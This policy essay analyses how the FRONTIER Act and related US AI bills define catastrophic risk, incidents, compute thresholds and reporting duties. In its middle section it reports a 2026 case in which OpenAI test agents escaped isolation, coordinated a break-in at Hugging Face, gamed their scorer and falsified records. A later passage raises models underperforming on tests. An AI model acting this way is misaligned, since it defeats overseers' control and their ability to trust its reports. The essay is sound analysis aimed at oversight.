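A statutory list of causes reflects what legislators feared when they wrote it. The legal scholar Kolt warns in a 2024 article on "algorithmic black swans" of rare and very harmful events that are hard to forecast but look obvious afterwards. AI abilities can appear suddenly, and developers see only those they test for. In Kolt's examples, farm management software causes large-scale crop failures, and chatbots subtly change the values of millions of users or the outcome of elections. Such harms would come from interactions among software, companies and institutions, so an investigator might never trace them to a single faulty model.

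A narrow mandate also limits what officials learn. If they can ask only about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, they will collect little evidence of any other danger, and Congress may never find out that the definition has a gap.

A wider mandate, however, spreads the same staff over more work. Suppose reviewers with a narrow mandate would prevent 60 percent of the catastrophes that come from the listed causes and none of the others, while reviewers with a wide mandate would prevent 40 percent of every kind. If a share *q* of catastrophes would come from unlisted causes, the narrow mandate prevents 0.6(1 − *q*) of the total and the wide one prevents 0.4. The wide mandate prevents more only when *q* is greater than one third.

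Nobody knows *q*, but Kolt in effect argues that it is high. The U.S. House bill lowers *q* by including models that evade control, whatever kind of damage they cause. It would cover an AI agent that escaped its operator and ruined $2 billion of crops, but not farm software that followed its instructions and gave disastrous advice.

### Four cases under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose copies of one AI agent, acting without supervision, cheat 20,000 businesses out of $60,000 each over a year. The thefts total $1.2 billion, but they count only if they form a single "incident," which the Act doesn't define. Insurers have fought over similar wording. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, juries disagreed about whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one "occurrence" or two, because the insurers used different policy forms.

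A drafter could add: "Losses from the same fault in a model within any 30-day period are a single incident." The thefts in the example, at about $100 million a month, would still fall short of the threshold. A one-year period would include them but would also bring the office closer to ordinary consumer protection.

The Act excludes lost equity value for a good reason. A 0.1 percent fall in the share price of a $1 trillion company wipes out $1 billion, and shares move that much on many ordinary days. But the exclusion has no upper limit, so even a crash that halved people's retirement savings would not count.

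Repealing the exclusion would not be enough to cover such a crash. If trading agents followed their instructions and together started a panic, none of them would have evaded control, launched a cyberattack or committed theft, so the harm would still have none of the causes the Act lists. If an agent stole $2 billion of shares, however, the theft would count, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves.

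A narrow mandate could miss gradual political or economic harm. Suppose that over ten years, employers and officials hand so many decisions to AI that citizens can no longer challenge those decisions effectively. The Act does not cover this, because there is no single incident. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, might also miss it, even though the bill lists the erosion of civil liberties and labor markets as harms. It defines an adverse AI incident as "an incident" that involves one of the listed harms, so a court could decide that gradual erosion does not qualify.

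This omission is less damaging than it seems. Suspending one company's model for 90 days would do little to reverse a change that took ten years and involved thousands of organizations. Legislators also have time to pass a law designed for slow harm. This reasoning fails if the harm weakens the legislature itself, for instance by making elections less fair, which is the strongest reason to have somebody watch for slow harm early.

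In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software, and it had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some details are uncertain because the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on AI tools, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts.

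The attack matches the causes in the Act's definition, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and arguably evaded their developer's control. But it was too small to qualify, because it killed nobody and no one seems to have put the damage anywhere near $1 billion.

But the definition covers future risk as well as past harm. Once officials knew that hundreds of agents could coordinate an attack on an outside company, they could reasonably have found that the next target might be a bank or a hospital network. That finding would have allowed the secretary of commerce to suspend the models. Another secretary could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because the Act sets no minimum probability.

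The Act also covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI reported that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had not intended to release. S. 2938 would probably have missed this prototype despite its longer list of harms. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive post from an institute that warns about superintelligence, notes that the bill requires disclosure before deployment but not before training or internal use.

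### Does "critical safety incident" fill the gap?

The Act's duty to report critical safety incidents would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because it covers any loss of control, even a harmless one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 analysis from the Canary Institute, interprets "loss of control" to include any model breaking out of its testing environment, and recommends that the sponsors define the term to make that interpretation secure.

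Deceiving the developer is another trigger, but under the Act it counts only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The trigger for loss of control has no exception for evaluations. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so its lawyers could have argued that the exception covered this deception.

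According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began containing it before it knew OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, ten days after the attack began. The Act would have required OpenAI to report confidentially to the government within 72 hours of learning enough to believe an incident had occurred. It would not have required OpenAI to tell the public any sooner.

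| Case | Catastrophic risk? | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 thefts by copies of one agent | Only if they form a "single incident" | Yes, if the developer has lost control |
| Trading agents cause a share crash while following instructions | No | No |
| Gradual political or economic harm | No | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | Not for the damage done; arguably yes for continued use of the models | Yes, as loss of control |

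The reporting duty therefore fills the gap only where control fails, and it mainly gives the government information rather than power. The under secretary must review each report and may require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment. But *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Act contains no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. Only the private verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary, and they assess roughly five companies.

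Reports of harmless events can still be useful when counted together. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A regular count would show, before anyone was hurt, whether such behavior was becoming more common.

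Representative Suhas Subramanyam says in Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) that the bill assumes companies will contain their models, but he would like it to include explicit containment guidelines. Officials could enforce a containment rule without first predicting 51 casualties. The rule would widen the mandate, but officials would find it hard to stretch into a general power over AI if Congress limited it to frontier models and the means of isolating them.

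### A compute threshold that officials can only raise

Officials may raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations but not lower it, although better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations each year.

If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, it falls by a factor of 1,024 in ten years. A capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would then take about 10²³, or about a thousandth of the threshold. In general, if the halving time is *h* years, the computation needed after *t* years is 10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

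*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate a halving time of about 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies these figures and the one-year assumption to a ten-year period.

| Halving time | Reduction after ten years | Operations then needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | About 380 times | 2.6 × 10²³ |
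| 12 months | 1,024 times | 1 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | About 33,000 times | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 5 months | About 17 million times | 6 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is hard to believe, because one powerful AI chip could perform that many operations in an afternoon. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also gives a reason to doubt the eight-month figure for small developers. It found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. But even the slowest rate in the table would leave the threshold hundreds of times too high after a decade.

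The first gap could open much sooner. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, a later developer could reproduce it below the threshold after about 3.3 years at the one-year rate, or 2.2 years at the eight-month rate.

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Act counts the operations used to train and modify the small model, but does not mention those used for the larger one. An emergency order against the larger model would extend to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the secretary would have to issue that order first, and it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them.

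The Act's criterion could support a lower threshold, because the under secretary must take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". The under secretary might conclude that the right threshold was 10²⁴ and still have to leave it at 10²⁶. The under secretary would not have to report that conclusion, because the Act requires a published decision only on whether an increase is warranted. Adding this sentence to the Act would help: "If the criterion supports a lower threshold, the Under Secretary shall publish that threshold and propose it to Congress."

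The one-way rule sensibly lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, because an official who could lower it could bring thousands of small developers under the Act without a vote. *Congress moves at tech pace* would reverse the rule. Officials could then cover dangerous models that fall below the current threshold, but they could no longer exempt harmless ones above it.

Legislators may well need to release some companies from the mandate. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in ten years. Many more companies could then afford to cross a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including some whose models were no longer among the most advanced. A fixed threshold would cover more companies that posed little danger while missing more that did, and raising or lowering it could not correct both errors.

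The definition's dollar figure has a similar problem. The Act does not adjust its $1 billion property-damage threshold for inflation, and the under secretary cannot change it. With inflation at 3 percent a year, $1 billion in 30 years would be worth about $410 million in today's money. Officials could then act on much smaller disasters than the founders had in mind, without anyone having decided to lower the threshold.

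### What should an AI review body cover?

Supporters of a broad mandate want an AI law to protect workers and civil liberties as well as lives. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the longer draft behind the FRONTIER Act a giveaway to the industry "at the expense of American workers". The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that thresholds based on computation overlook how people use a system. A small model that helps employers reject job applicants could harm thousands of people without coming near 10²⁶ operations.

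This is a convincing reason for somebody to regulate such models, but not necessarily for the catastrophe office to do it. AI Now itself notes that existing agencies can already regulate particular uses, as the FDA does for medical devices. Judging whether hiring software discriminates also requires different expertise from judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked the Senate for binding federal standards on advanced AI that would leave states free to add their own. Under this compromise, the federal body could keep a narrow mandate without preventing states from addressing other harms. The FRONTIER Act would allow states to do this for many uses of AI, but not in the three areas where it overrides state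 law.

A broad mandate can also win support from people who want different things from it. The MIRI post praises S. 2938 for its focus on catastrophic risks and superintelligence and does not discuss its clause on labor markets. A critic in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) thinks the program would be "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". If labor groups and opponents of superintelligence both helped to pass the bill, both could fairly claim the same office's time, and officials could cite the statute to expand in either direction.

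Supporters of a narrow mandate value predictability. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" by focusing on the largest companies and most advanced models. A stricter version of this position would confine any national body to mass-casualty risks. Dropping property damage would remove the inflation problem, and the body would have little excuse to study hiring software. But it would have to ignore an attack that erased a country's bank records without injuring anyone. After the Hugging Face break-in, officials could more easily have predicted a billion dollars of damage than 51 casualties, so this version would have weakened the case for acting.

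Others would give experts a broad standard and trust their judgment. AI Now proposes that the law creating an AI agency expressly empower the agency to interpret ambiguities, which would reduce the effect of the *Loper Bright* ruling. Kolt wants regulators to keep trying different strategies and to give more weight to worst-case outcomes. Broad discretion would let officials respond to a new danger in weeks instead of waiting years for Congress.

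Ethics boards are a warning about this approach, since vague terms and one-sided blame led them to review too much. An AI office would face pressure for less oversight from companies with good lawyers before an accident, and for more from an angry public after one. Under a broad standard, it might be lenient for years and then suddenly become sweeping, much as federal officials suspended research across whole universities around 2000.

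Congress could instead give one body wide authority to investigate and another a narrow power to restrict. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a plane crash. This body could investigate and report the causes of a trading panic or a wave of small thefts, while the other could suspend models only over catastrophic risk. The investigative body would need its own statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, existed only under an executive order, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation.

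### Updating the mandate without letting it creep

A law could cover any model that gives more than a stated amount of help with a weapon in a standard test, however little computation was used to train it. Such a test measures the danger more directly than computation does, but it can't be run until the model exists, whereas developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training starts. A sensible law would keep the compute threshold and also cover smaller models that exceed the capability threshold.

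Whoever writes the tests would control the mandate's scope. If officials could add a test of political persuasion, they could extend the mandate to elections without amending the statute. The law should therefore limit the tests to the causes already in its definition.

Test results can also mislead. OpenAI's agents worked hard to fool a scorer so they would appear successful. A model might likewise learn to perform badly on a test if a high score would lead to restrictions.

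The standard should also be absolute. The Center for American Progress describes "frontier" models by comparing them with today's most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as models improve. That works for describing the industry, but a model's help with a nerve agent is just as dangerous after better models exist.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes using the company rather than the model as the trigger for regulation. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part, because its revenue and spending tests apply only to developers that have already trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. If Congress removed that condition, the Act would cover a rich company that had found a very efficient training method, but it would still miss a small company that copied the method.

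Officials could send Congress a revised threshold every two years, as under S. 2938, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. But Congress might not vote. If the computation needed for a capability halves every eight months, it falls eightfold between proposals. If Congress ignored three proposals in a row, the threshold would be about 500 times too high.

Congress could avoid repeated votes by writing the change into the original law: "The threshold shall fall by half on January 1 of each year until it reaches 10²⁴ operations." It would reach that floor in the seventh year. Legislators would have chosen every reduction in advance, so the wider coverage would not be mission creep. But if efficiency improved more slowly than they expected, the law would cover harmless models, and officials would still need the power to raise the threshold.

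A narrow mandate can allow temporary additions, as American drug law does. The Controlled Substances Act lets the attorney general ban a new drug for two years, with a possible third, while officials study it. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power against a whole class of fentanyl-related substances. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025.

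An AI law could say: "The Secretary may add a cause to the definition of catastrophic risk for 18 months. The addition lapses unless Congress enacts it, and the Secretary may not repeat it." The casualty and damage thresholds would still apply, so the Secretary could add crop failures caused by farm software but not small frauds. A stock market crash would also stay outside the Act, because only Congress could repeal the exclusion for equity.

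The fentanyl ban suggests that Congress may well make such additions permanent, since few legislators want to vote to let a safeguard lapse. Permanent additions would still require a recorded vote, with up to 18 months of evidence about the new danger. But an official could start the process alone, and legislators who would never have proposed an addition might find it hard to oppose once it was in force.
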